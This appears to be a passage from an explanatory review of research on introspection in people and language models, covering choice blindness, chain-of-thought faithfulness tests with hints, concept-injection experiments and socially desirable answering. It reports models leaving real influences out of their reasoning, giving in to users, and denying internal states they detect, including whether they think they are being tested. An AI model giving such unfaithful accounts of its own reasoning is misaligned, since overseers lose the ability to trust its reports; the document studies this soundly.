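On the first three judgments, the readers made much the same mistakes as people who had nothing to introspect on. If the readers had been observing their own minds badly, they should have made different mistakes. More likely, both groups were applying the same common beliefs about what affects people's opinions.

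The last row shows that the readers were right about what had affected their judgments of intelligence, but so were the outsiders, whose guesses correlated .98 with the real effects. Everyone knows that good academic results make a person seem clever, so the readers didn't need self-knowledge to be right.

### Reasons for a choice nobody made

In 2005, Petter Johansson and colleagues reported a failure they called choice blindness. Participants looked at photographs of two faces, picked the more attractive one, and then explained their choice while looking at the photograph again. On some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the face they had rejected. Participants noticed about 13% of the swaps at the time, or about 26% including those they only later said they had noticed.

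Those who didn't notice often explained why they preferred the face they had turned down. According to *People confabulate with high confidence*, researchers have since found the same effect in economic decisions, political preferences and moral judgments.

These explanations can't describe what caused the choice, because the participants chose the other face. But they believed they had chosen the face in front of them, and may have described what was attractive about it. The experiment shows that people can easily invent reasons afterwards without realising it, but not how often their reasons for real choices are wrong.

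### Influences that only show up across groups

Critics soon objected that Nisbett and Wilson had asked people about influences that no individual could have seen. Each student either memorised "ocean" and "moon" or didn't, and the effect appeared only when the researchers compared the two groups.

Suppose memorising the word pair raises the share of people who say "Tide" from 10% to 20%. Of 100 people who memorised it, 20 say "Tide", but about 10 of them would have said it anyway. If all 20 deny that the pair influenced them, about half are right, and the experiment can't show which half.

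Nisbett and Wilson partly allowed for this by comparing the number of people who reported an influence with the estimated number who had been influenced. For some words nobody reported an influence, while for others the number of reports was up to 2.4 times the estimate. So even as a group, the students didn't know which word pairs had influenced them.

The job applicant study has a different weakness, because its correlations compare group averages. The results do count against generally accurate reports, since the averages would have been accurate if every reader had described her own influences accurately. But if each report combined a common belief with a little private knowledge of how that reader differed from the others, averaging would keep the belief and cancel out the knowledge. Each correlation also rests on only five details. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller reanalysed the study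 in a 1978 reply and found clear evidence that people had some access to their mental processes.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects on more philosophical grounds that the stocking study tested whether people knew the causes of their decision, not whether they could observe themselves deciding. A shopper might be fully aware of comparing how sheer the stockings looked without knowing that the last pair looked better because of its position. This is a fair defence of introspection, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what the decision depended on.

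### People who know their own weights

In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem of comparing groups by having each person make 100 choices. In one study, each choice was between two rental homes that differed on nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Afterwards, participants reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers estimated the weights that best explained each person's choices and compared them with the reported weights.

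They also paid outsiders to work out the weights of people in the original studies, after showing them all of that person's choices.

| Choices | People's own reports and estimated weights (r) | Paid outsiders' reports and estimated weights (r) |
|---|---|---|
| Homes to rent | .80 | .63 |
| Films | .57 | .32 |

A repeat of the homes study with a different set of choices for each person produced a correlation of .86. The researchers also described the homes task to 147 decision scientists, who on average expected a correlation of .44.

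About half of the people choosing homes based their choice on a single attribute, which is easy to report. Among the others, the average correlation was still .75. People were less accurate in reporting which shortcuts they had used; 35% identified the right combination, compared with 17% expected by chance.

Morris and colleagues treat these results as a challenge to Nisbett and Wilson, and the results are good evidence that people often know more about their choices than a well-informed outsider does. But the two sets of experiments tested different kinds of influence. The researchers listed the homes' attributes in a table and told people to pay attention to how they chose. People also accept kitchen quality as a reason to rent a home, but they don't think being on the right is a reason to prefer a pair of stockings. People seem to be fairly good at reporting how they weigh considerations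 they know they are weighing, but poor at reporting influences they wouldn't count as reasons.

Some of the advantage over outsiders could also come from what people already knew about themselves, such as that they hate small homes. Morris and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the whole advantage, because people with more experience of renting weren't more accurate. To settle the question, they suggest secretly changing how people choose, for example with subtle visual cues, and checking whether their reports change too.

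### Hidden preferences in GPT-4o

Researchers can give a language model new preferences and then ask the model about them. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, did this with GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini. They invented 100 characters who each made one type of decision. Macbeth, for example, always chose between flats. For each character, they drew five random weights between −100 and +100 for features of the options, so Macbeth was as likely to dislike high ceilings as to like them.

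They then fine-tuned each model on 50 choices per character. The training examples showed which flat Macbeth would pick but never stated his weights. When the models made new choices for the characters, the weights implied by those choices closely matched the intended ones (r = .84 and .87).

In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute. The table compares these reports with the weights implied by the models' choices.

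| What the models reported on | GPT-4o (r) | GPT-4o mini (r) |
|---|---|---|
| The characters' weights, before the models had learned them | .10 | −.01 |
| The characters' weights, after learning them from choices | .54 | .50 |
| The same, after training on accurate reports about other characters | .74 | .75 |
| Untrained weights for new characters, before training on accurate reports | .46 | .40 |
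| Untrained weights for new characters, after training on accurate reports | .71 | .70 |

The first two rows are strong evidence that the models weren't just guessing what people usually like. The models also couldn't have worked out the weights from their own choices, because those choices weren't in the conversation.

A correlation of .54 doesn't require very precise knowledge, though. Suppose the weights are spread evenly between −100 and +100, and a model reports only whether the character likes or dislikes each attribute, with no indication of how strongly. If it gets the direction right with probability p, whatever the size of the weight, the correlation is

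r = (2p − 1) × √3/2

A model that was right about the direction 81% of the time would reach .54, and one that was right 93% of the time would reach .75.

The last two rows matter most for practical use because they concern preferences that the researchers hadn't trained into the models. The improvement is encouraging, but these preferences probably follow common sense, so another model might have guessed many of them. This result is therefore weaker evidence of self-knowledge than the result for random weights.

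### Stored knowledge or live monitoring

Plunkett and colleagues say they don't know whether the models were introspecting. One possibility is that a model detects how strongly ceiling height is affecting its decision and reports that. Another is that training on Macbeth's choices taught the model to choose low ceilings for Macbeth and also taught it that Macbeth likes low ceilings. It could then report that Macbeth likes low ceilings without monitoring how it makes the choice.

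People explain their decisions both from what they notice while deciding and from what they already know about themselves. You might notice yourself hesitating over a flat because of the traffic, or you might already know that you hate noise and give that as your reason without noticing anything about this particular decision.

Live monitoring and stored knowledge both predict accurate reports in an unchanged model, so higher accuracy can't distinguish them. Training on accurate reports doesn't help either, because it could teach the model to monitor its decisions or to retrieve stored facts more reliably. *Can LLMs Introspect?* argues that a convincing test needs a situation in which the two explanations predict different reports. For example, researchers could temporarily alter the model's internal activity so that ceiling height matters more to its choice, without teaching it anything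 new about Macbeth. The report should then change if the model is monitoring its decision and stay the same if it is relying on stored knowledge.

The difference matters to users when a model's behaviour changes, because a stored description that is accurate for ordinary decisions can leave out an unusual influence in the current prompt.

### Influences missing from written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. To test whether this reasoning accurately records how a model decided, researchers add a hint to a question and, if the answer changes, check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

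Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Each answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with hints pointing to a randomly chosen wrong answer. The text hints switched 10,276 answers to the suggested one. Young then had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether the reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint. A second method searched for key phrases and passed unclear cases to three other models.

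| Hint | Answers changed | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the second method |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 36% | 69% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 2,034 | 54% | 97% |
| Data attached to the question list it as correct | 1,531 | 70% | 60% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 2,829 | 78% | 81% |
| It comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79% | 88% |
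| All | 10,276 | 70% | 83% |

The models differed widely, from 40% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale on Sonnet's judgments. Larger models weren't clearly better.

The two methods disagree most about the professor, probably because they count different things. Suppose a model writes that the professor favours C and that it will solve the problem itself, then answers C. The phrase search counts this as an acknowledgement, but a stricter judge may not, because the model never wrote that it relied on the professor.

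The results also depend on how obvious the hint is. Young reports that Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 39% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 25%. Young's own figure for DeepSeek-R1 is 75%, but his hints were more explicit, his judge may have been more generous and the model may have been updated. The higher figure therefore doesn't show that models have become more likely to acknowledge what influenced their answers.

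Some omissions may also be correct, for the same reason that some of the people who said "Tide" were right. Young ran each question only once with each hint, and an answer can change by chance. Moving the target answer to the top of the list, without any text hint, led to 186 switches to that answer. Chance changes on that scale would hardly affect the total, but they could account for more than a quarter of the 650 changes in the first row.

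Other experiments found even less acknowledgement. In *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026), older models that weren't built for long reasoning gave up correct answers to factual questions after a user wrote "I think the answer is X." A keyword search of 109 chains of thought from these cases flagged two, and neither referred to the user's remark.

Whether a model acknowledges an influence also depends on where the influence appears. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, gave 15 models information about a user's preferences, such as their political views. All the models were more likely to say they were tailoring their answer when the information was in the user's message than when identical text came back from a tool, such as an email search. They also said so more often when the text stated the preference outright. Answers matched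 the preference only about half the time, and each issue had two sides, so some matches were probably coincidences that the models had no reason to acknowledge.

### What an omission means

If the chain of thought doesn't mention a factor, that is weak evidence that the factor had no effect. The reasoning also sometimes seems to justify an answer the model already had. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. Analysis of the model's internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from 4 to choose an intermediate value that would give that result.

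*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) supports this. In a sample of 100 questions, 58% of answers given without a hint included at least one reasoning step that made a real difference to the answer, compared with 15% of answers given with a hint. Answers given with a hint apparently depended less on the reasoning and more on the hint.

Written reasoning can still affect a model's answer. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, one model gave in to users who were wrong about arithmetic 79% of the time at one stage of its training, but only 19% of the time when it reasoned before answering. At a later stage, reasoning cut the rate from 90% to 1%. On factual questions, the model gave in more than 60% of the time even with reasoning. Working through a sum can reveal that the user is wrong, but reasoning can't supply a fact that the model doesn't firmly know.

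An omission also doesn't show that the model was hiding something. Young suggests that models suppress what they know, because a rough keyword count found mentions of hints in their reasoning about 87% of the time but in their final answers only 29%. But the prompt asked them to select an answer, not to list what had influenced it. A model that omits an influence might still be able to name it if asked, which is the ability Plunkett and colleagues tested. Penalising certain statements in a model's reasoning during training may also remove the statements without removing the behaviour they describe.

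The difference between reasoning and final answers matters in practice because many users see only the final answer. Mentions of the hint appeared in 93% of GPT-OSS-120B's chains of thought and in none of its final answers.

### Changing the supposed cause

Suppose a company uses a model to screen job applications, and the model rejects one and gives the reason that the applicant has never managed anyone. The company can test this by adding two years of management experience to the application, changing nothing else, and running each version 20 times in new conversations. If rejections fall from 18 to 5, management experience clearly matters. A fall from 12 to 8 could easily be chance, so the company would need more runs.

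It should also test things the model didn't mention. Perhaps the file contains a recruiter's note saying "not sure about this one". The company can remove the note, run the application again and check both the decisions and the explanations. For any detail it changes, there are four possible results:

| | The explanations cite the detail | The explanations don't cite the detail |
|---|---|---|
| **The decision changes** | They name a real influence | They leave out a real influence |
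| **The decision stays the same** | They give a reason that made no difference in this case | There is no sign of an influence |

The bottom left result can occur even if the model values management experience, because an applicant who also lacks a required qualification will be rejected either way. The company should therefore repeat the test on borderline applications, where a single detail can change the outcome.

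If the decision and the explanation change together, the company has learned something true about how the model screens applicants, but it hasn't shown that the model knows its own reasons. To show that, the company would have to find that the model's explanations provide information beyond what another model could guess from the same applications.

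## Reading a report of a current internal state

Other people can observe a decision, so an experimenter can test someone's explanation of it by changing the supposed cause. Reports such as "I have a vivid picture of my kitchen" and "I feel calm" describe experiences only the speaker has access to, so nobody else can compare the report with the experience.

### Careful introspection in people

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* (2008) that people often get even their current experience wrong. If people stare straight ahead and slowly bring a playing card in from the side, it has to come surprisingly close to the centre before they can name it, although most think they see a whole scene fairly clearly. In another of his examples, his wife tells him that he seems angry about doing the dishes. He looks inward, finds no anger and sincerely denies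 it, but she may be right, because she can see his face.

Some disputes have no such outside evidence. Some people who reflect carefully on their thinking find an experience of thought separate from any images or inner words, while others find only the images and words. Either their minds differ greatly or some of them are wrong about what is happening in their own heads.

The psychologist Russell Hurlburt also distrusts casual reports, but thinks people can give much better ones with training and better questions. His participants carry a beeper that goes off at random a few times a day. They note what they were experiencing just before the beep, and an interviewer asks them about those moments within a day or so. Over several days they learn to describe the moment and leave out their theories about themselves. Using this method with 30 students, Heavey and Hurlburt (2008) found inner speech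 in about a quarter of the moments on average, but the share ranged from none to about three quarters across students.

Hurlburt and Schwitzgebel jointly interviewed a woman about what she was experiencing whenever a random beeper sounded, and published the transcripts in *Describing Inner Experience?* (2007). At the end, Hurlburt still trusted her careful descriptions of single moments much more than Schwitzgebel did. Schwitzgebel worried that her assumptions and the interviewers' questions had shaped them. Hurlburt is probably right that it is better to ask about one moment than about a person's whole mental life, since people also judge their abilities more accurately when the questions are specific. But training can make reports more consistent without making them more accurate, and neither man had an independent way to check whether this had happened with hers.

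### Planting a state and asking about it

With a language model, an experimenter can choose the internal state first and ask about it afterwards, as in concept injection. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer takes as input. Lindsey asked a model to "Tell me about" a word, such as "dust", and recorded the activations at one layer just before the reply. He then subtracted the average activations for other words, which left a vector that roughly represents dust.

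In a new conversation, he told the model that he could inject thoughts into its mind and would do so on some trials. He then asked whether it detected one and, if so, what it was about. On injection trials, he changed the activations from just before the question until the end of the reply:

new activations = original activations + strength × concept vector

The conversation never mentions dust, so a model that only reads its input could not name it. On control trials, the experimenter added nothing.

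The success rate of about 20% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 applies to the best strength and the best layer, roughly two-thirds of the way through the network. Neither model claimed to detect anything in 100 control trials, though the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%. Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal".

How the model fails depends partly on the strength of the injection. When the injection is weak, the model usually reports nothing. When it is too strong, the concept dominates the response. With "vegetables" injected, Opus 4.1 replied that "fruits and vegetables are good for me". At intermediate strengths, the model sometimes denied the injection while showing its effects, as in "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

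### Lindsey's four criteria

Lindsey counts a reply as introspective awareness only if it meets four criteria.

| Criterion | What it requires | How concept injection tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The description is right | The experimenter knows which concept he injected |
| Grounding | A different state would have led to a different description | The experimenter changes the concept or injects nothing |
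| Internality | The model doesn't work out its state by reading its own output | The model has to report the injection before it mentions the concept |
| Metacognitive representation | The model represents the fact that it is in the state | The model has to answer whether it notices a thought, which takes more than blurting out the concept |

One failed trial shows why internality matters. The model first denied any injection, then mentioned "my typical amphitheaters", remarked that this was odd and reported a thought about amphitheatres. It may have inferred the thought from its own output, as a reader would.

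The fourth criterion is the hardest to test. Suppose someone stimulates a network so that it tends to produce the word "love", then asks what it is thinking about. The model might begin "I am thinking about", as most replies would, and then produce "love" because of the stimulation. It could give this correct answer without recognising anything about its own state. Asking whether it notices an injected thought is a better test, because a tendency to produce "love" doesn't directly lead to a "yes". Lindsey acknowledges that even this test provides only indirect evidence of a metacognitive representation.

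Lindsey also checked two simpler explanations. Injection might make the model say yes to everything, but it didn't increase yes answers to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no. The model might also claim a detection because that lets it talk about the concept. He therefore invited it to name any concept if it detected nothing, and Opus 4.1 still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials.

Another experiment resembles the choice-blindness studies. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", as Opus 4.1's reply and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model called it an accident. When he also injected the "bread" vector into its activations from before the reply, the model accepted the word as intended, although it had never chosen it. It was apparently checking its earlier activations to decide whether the word was its own. Participants in the choice-blindness studies failed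 to make a similar check against the face they had chosen.

These abilities depend heavily on the question. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injection raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but just two of 50 replies hinted at the injected concept.

### Noticing an injection or noticing something odd

In Lindsey's trials, the model's activations are unusual exactly when he has altered them, so a model that can only detect that something is odd would score just as well as one that can detect an alteration. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel tested these two abilities separately in *Can LLMs Introspect?* by adding a third kind of trial, which they call "gaslight". They tell the model in the prompt that it is obsessed with some concept and that everything it wants to say relates to that concept, but they inject nothing.

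In the first test, which offered only the original choice between an injection and no injection, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B behaved much like Claude. They gave few false alarms on ordinary trials but reported injections on many gaslight trials. That result is weak on its own, because the models had no option to answer that the prompt was manipulating them.

When the researchers added that option, Llama performed near chance and chose "injection" too often, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B also largely reproduced Lindsey's result with two options but failed with three. Models that can detect an injection therefore can't reliably tell it from an ordinary instruction, even when the instruction is visible.

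How much this counts against introspection depends on how introspection is defined. You can notice that you feel dizzy without knowing whether a virus or the motion of a boat is the cause, and most people would say you had noticed something about yourself. But this does count against accepting the rest of a model's account, such as its claim that somebody inserted the thought.

Singh and colleagues also argue that no accuracy score could establish introspection in the strong sense, in which a system represents facts about its own representations. A short program could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceeded a threshold. Its reports could be very accurate without the program monitoring itself in any richer sense than a thermostat does.

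Privileged access is even harder to show when experimenters measure a state instead of planting one. In an earlier experiment by Li Ji-An and colleagues, models learned from examples to predict labels computed from their own activations while they read short descriptions of right and wrong actions. Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier could predict some of these labels just as well from the words alone, without seeing the later activations. When they made the labels arbitrary, so that the meaning of the text no longer helped, the models did little better than always guessing the most common label. Planting a state avoids this problem because the text is the same whether or not the experimenter injects anything.

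### Detection without identification

Naming the injected concept seems like better evidence than answering yes, but injection also makes a model more likely to mention that concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, argue that this effect explains most correct names. On their account, the model detects that something is unusual but not what it is, and then guesses.

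Researchers injected 821 concepts into two large open models, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. When Qwen detected an injection but named a specific wrong concept, its answer was "apple" 75% of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21%. The wrong guesses tended to be common, pleasant, concrete words, regardless of the injected concept. If the models had partial access to the concept, we would expect their wrong guesses to resemble it, such as "sea" for "ocean".

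Two further experiments separated detection from naming. In the first, the researchers inserted the concept word into the conversation beforehand, so that the model appeared to have said "Bread" instead of its usual "Ok". At the layers where this helped most, it raised Qwen's rate of correct naming by 18 percentage points and its detection rate by 11. In the second, they stopped the injection before the reply began, and correct naming fell sharply. Correct naming therefore seems to depend largely on the injection continuing while the model writes.

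Their controls also show how easily injection produces false claims. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. Even at a layer where it distinguished the two, it reported in 29% of coherent replies that it felt as though it had hands, and agreed in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injections in itself more often than it made either of these false claims, so it does detect some injections, but not all of its yes answers can be counted as detections.

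A later study, *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), found a model that is better at naming injected concepts. The study tested models that take both images and text, and counted a trial as a success only if the model named the concept as something it had thought rather than seen. Gemma 3 27B succeeded on 33% of trials with new concepts. It also named the concept more often when asked about its thoughts than when researchers injected the concept without asking about thoughts, so the injection making the model more likely to mention the concept doesn't fully explain its success.

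| Model | Study | Detected an injection | Detected and named it | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Lindsey | – | About 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Qwen3 235B | Lederman and Mahowald | 54% | 14% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Lederman and Mahowald | 32% | 13% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | *Did I See It or Think It?* | – | 33% | 3 of 972 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | *Did I See It or Think It?* | 61% | 3% | None |

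Readers can't use the table to rank the models, because the studies used different prompts and scoring. Lederman and Mahowald's figures also come from the best layer for each measure and leave out incoherent replies, which were common at high injection strengths. The table does show that a model can detect injections without being able to name them, since Qwen3-VL detected most injections but could name hardly any.

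Gemma 3 27B is also one of the models that failed to distinguish injections from gaslight prompts. The two results are compatible because Gemma may have some access to which concept is unusually active but none to how it became active.

### Retests on other models

The basic result doesn't appear in every study. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports a search across layers and strengths that found no case meeting Lindsey's strict definition. Lederman and Mahowald, however, got correct names from the same model up to 13% of the time. The difference probably comes from the settings and scoring, but an ability that appears or disappears with such choices can't be relied on in ordinary use.

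*LLM Introspection* (Shiller, 2026), published by the research group Eleos AI, is the broadest retest. Shiller ran the existing experiments on a wide range of models and tested how much of the apparent introspection had other explanations. Much of it did, and Shiller concludes that these explanations generally undermine the case for introspection, though the results are "fairly messy". A model might also detect an injected thought but deny it because it has learned that an AI doesn't have thoughts.

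The most plausible candidates for introspection are closed models such as Claude, and only their developers can inject anything into them. Shiller therefore argues that researchers with this access now have to show that their models are different, which seems fair. Lindsey's controls are good, but he didn't run gaslight trials. Another easy control to add would be asking the model about injections in a different model.

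### States that a model denies

A model can also contain information about an injection and still answer no when asked about it. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found this in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B in *Latent Introspection*. They injected a concept only while the model processed the first exchange of a conversation, whose text they had fixed beforehand. They then stopped the injection and asked the model about it. Language models store and reuse some of their activations from earlier text, so any trace of the concept had to come from those stored activations.

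The researchers measured the probability the model gave to "yes" instead of collecting replies. It was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one, so the model's answer was practically useless for detecting an injection. They also applied the logit lens, a technique that converts a middle layer's activations into the word the model would produce if it stopped there. Near layer 60 of 64, the probability of "yes" after an injection came close to 100% in some conditions. The last two or three layers then sharply reduced it.

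The wording of the prompt made a large difference. When the researchers added a document explaining how a model could have access to its earlier activations, the probability of "yes" rose to 39.9% after an injection but was only 0.8% without one. If we treat these averages as hit and false-alarm rates, d′ rises from about 0.1 to about 2.2, so the document made the model better at detecting injections, not just more likely to say yes. Filler text of the same length had little effect with the same question.

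This resembles Hurlburt's reply to Schwitzgebel that poor reports may come from poor questions. It has the same weakness, because a prompt that works well for one model can work badly for another. The same document lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 75% to 38%, which is worse than guessing.

Injection also seems to make the model less sure in general. It hardly changed answers to obvious factual questions, but it shifted answers to confusing ones, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 26 percentage points. In some conditions, answers to the confusing questions shifted more than answers about injection. The 39-point shift with the informative document is larger than any of these shifts, so it is better evidence.

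Lederman and Mahowald found the same hidden signal in other models. On trials where these models coherently denied an injection, the ratio of "yes" to "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than on trials without an injection. Injection lowered that ratio on simple questions whose answer was no, so a general push towards "yes" can't explain the signal.

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar, Yang and colleagues found that the model answers "no" by default, and that signs of an injection work by switching off the features that produce this answer. When they weakened the model's tendency to refuse requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. This suggests that training a model to be an assistant can make it deny what it detects. But the same training also seems to improve detection, which is strongest when the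 model answers as its trained assistant character. Lindsey's models without post-training did no better than chance.

A denial can therefore be as inaccurate as a claim, or more so. Suppose an experimenter injects something on 50 of 100 trials, and the model detects 20% of the injections with no false alarms. All ten of its reports of an injection will be correct, but 40 of its 90 denials will be wrong.

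A developer might ask a model whether it thinks it is being tested and get the answer no. The developer could then plant a representation of being tested in the model's activations, ask the same question and count how often the model still answers no. If it does so nearly every time, the original "no" is almost no evidence about what the model thinks, and reading its activations would be more useful.

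### Tracing the report inside the network

Two studies from autumn 2026 looked for the parts of a network that produce these reports. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, gave three fairly small models a list of ten words and injected a concept at one of the words or at none. Each model had to name the position of the injection or answer "none". The researchers scored only the first word of the answer, so the model couldn't use its own output as a clue.

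Averaged over several versions of the task, Gemma 3 12B found the right position 66% of the time, Qwen3 4B 54% and Llama 3.1 8B 44%. Guessing among the ten positions would give 10%. These rates are somewhat inflated, because the researchers kept only the concepts that worked best in earlier trials. Llama also reported a position in 37% of the trials where nothing was injected.

Zou and colleagues traced the answers to two groups of attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. About 32 "gate heads" in the middle layers affect whether the model reports any position, and one or two "router heads" in a later layer affect which position it reports. When they reset the gate heads to their values from a run without an injection, the models reported far fewer positions, even when the router heads still contained the location. This illustrates how a model can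 report no change while information about the change is still present.

The study also answers part of the objection from Singh and colleagues. Random vectors of the same size didn't help the models find the position, so the models weren't just reacting to large activations, as the simple program would. Accuracy also stayed low when the concept's name appeared in the list without an injection, so an out-of-place word wasn't enough. Zou and colleagues consider sensing an anomaly compatible with introspection if the anomaly is internal and the report depends on it in the right way. But they didn't test instructions like the gaslight prompts, which are harder to tell from an injection than a single word is.

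Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, compared accurate and inaccurate reporters. They trained Qwen3 32B to make choices for invented characters with random preferences, as in the experiment with Macbeth's flats. Early in training, the model's choices correlated strongly with those preferences (r = .82), but its reports correlated only weakly with its choices (r = .25). Later in training, these correlations rose to .92 and .83, although the researchers never trained the model to report.

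They then trained 32 pairs of models, each pair on one new character. One model in each pair started from the early version and the other from the late version. For each model, they measured which of the newly trained parts mattered for choosing and which for reporting. The overlap averaged 0.34 in the models that reported accurately and 0.08 in those that reported inaccurately, on a scale where 1 means the two patterns are identical.

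Someone could therefore check whether a report draws on the same information as the behaviour without judging whether the report is true, which would be very useful for states that nobody can verify. However, every accurate reporter came from the late version and every inaccurate one from the early version, so the overlap might reflect some other difference between the versions. A high overlap also can't show whether a report comes from live monitoring or stored knowledge.

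### Reports of feelings and consciousness

When Lindsey injected "constellations", Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought, named constellations and added that it "feels like a sudden awareness". The experiment confirms the injection and its content but provides no evidence for the feeling. The model could have taken that language from the prompt or from human writing. The same applies to the emotional reactions Opus described when Lindsey injected "appreciation" and "shutdown".

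Suppose an experimenter injected a representation of sadness into a model, and the model replied that it felt sad. The reply would depend on that representation, but a model also needs such a representation to follow a story about a sad character. The experiment could show that the report has an internal cause without showing that the model feels anything.

In people, introspective reports usually accompany conscious experience, so it is natural to treat them as evidence of it. Comsa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, separate the two. They reject a model's account of how it wrote a poem as introspection, but accept a model's correct inference about its own sampling temperature as a minimal case, presumably without any experience. (Later tests found that other models could guess the temperature just as well, which weakens the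 example but not the distinction.)

How much concept injection bears on consciousness depends on the theory of consciousness. Some philosophers hold that a state is conscious when the system represents itself as being in it. On that view, Lindsey's fourth criterion would matter a great deal, although his evidence for it is indirect. If consciousness depends on a living body, or on a kind of processing that language models lack, even perfect detection of injected concepts would be little evidence of consciousness. Philosophers also disagree about introspection in people. Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) notes that some link it closely to consciousness while others consider it an elaborate illusion.

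We believe other people's reports of pain partly because their bodies and behaviour are like ours. A language model's reports resemble ours because it learned from our writing, so the resemblance is much weaker evidence that it feels anything. A model's denial of feelings is no more reliable, since a model may deny even a state that researchers have planted in it, and developers may have trained it to deny having feelings.

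A reader can still check part of some of these reports. If a model tells a user "I feel unsure about this one", the user can find out whether its answers are wrong more often when it says so. If they are, the remark is useful as a warning, whether or not the model feels anything.

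## Allowing for the wording of the question and the model's training

A man who tells his doctor that he has two drinks a week may have lost count, or he may know the real number and prefer not to give it. Psychologists call the second problem socially desirable responding, which means giving answers that others will approve of. Asking him in private might get a more accurate number if he is embarrassed, but not if he has lost count. A language model may also have been trained to give a particular answer regardless of the facts.

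### Not knowing and not saying

In 1953, the psychologist Allen Edwards compared how desirable people considered various traits with how many people claimed to have them, and found a correlation of .87. Most people may really be fairly kind and honest, so this doesn't prove that anyone was lying. To detect flattering answers, psychologists wrote statements that are too good to be true. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) quotes one from a widely used scale, "I'm always willing to admit it when I make a mistake." Someone who agrees with many statements like this is probably giving flattering answers to other questions too.

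Researchers can also try to get a truer answer in the first place. The simplest way is to keep answers anonymous. A more elaborate one is the bogus pipeline, in which researchers attach people to a machine and falsely tell them it can detect lies. Michele Alexander and Terri Fisher used both in 2003, when they asked 201 American students about their sexual behaviour. The table shows the average number of partners the students reported.

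| Condition | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| The experimenter might see the answers | 2.6 | 3.7 |
| Anonymous | 3.4 | 4.2 |
| Attached to the supposed lie detector | 4.4 | 4.0 |

The women in the three conditions should have had about the same number of partners, so some were apparently leaving partners out when the experimenter might see their answers. The groups were small, so these averages are imprecise. The pattern was clearer for masturbation and pornography.

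Anonymity gives people less reason to lie but also less reason to answer carefully. The bogus pipeline requires researchers to deceive people, and it works only on those who believe the machine can detect lies.

Forced-choice questions ask people to pick between two equally flattering statements, such as "I am hard-working" and "I am kind", so they can't look good by claiming both. But someone who is very kind and very hard-working could give the same answers as someone who is neither.

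In a list experiment, half the participants see four harmless activities and say how many they have done. The other half see the same list with a sensitive activity added, such as driving drunk. If the averages are 2.0 and 2.2, about 20% of people have driven drunk, and nobody has had to admit it. The method can't show who did it, and it is much less precise than asking directly. If each half has 500 people and their counts have a standard deviation of 1, the margin of error on that 20% is about 12 percentage points. Asking all 1,000 directly would give a margin of about 2.5 points, if they told the truth.

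All these methods assume that people know the answer. If a fake lie detector changes what they report, some of them were probably withholding something. If their reports don't change, they may not know the answer, or they may not have believed the machine worked.

### The same remedies on models

Blandfort and Pawar tried several of these methods on language models. Their list experiment recovered nothing, and presenting the question as anonymous did not change the models' flat denials. They got better results (r = +.22) by making a model choose which of two situations was more likely to lead it astray, though asking about AI agents in general also helped.

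Blandfort and Pawar also tried randomised response. In the human version, a person privately tosses a coin, then answers truthfully if it lands heads and says yes if it lands tails, so a yes is never an admission. For one model, this produced a correlation of .47 on giving in to users. The information came from how often the model chose the deniable answer, not from truthful admissions, and they needed other data to determine the direction of the relation.

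These methods may fail on models. Removing the audience changes an embarrassed person's answer because that person adjusts it to whoever is listening, but a model may have learned that "I would not" is the right reply to this kind of question regardless of who is listening.

### When a model recognises a questionnaire

The best-known evidence that models give socially desirable answers comes from *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024). Salecha, Ireland and colleagues gave a range of models a 100-item Big Five questionnaire and varied how many questions each model saw at once. When models saw more questions together, their answers moved towards the desirable end of each trait, for example towards more extraversion and less neuroticism. GPT-4's answers shifted by 1.20 standard deviations on the human scale, which would move an average person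 to about the 88th percentile. Llama 3's shifted by 0.98. Newer models seemed to shift more.

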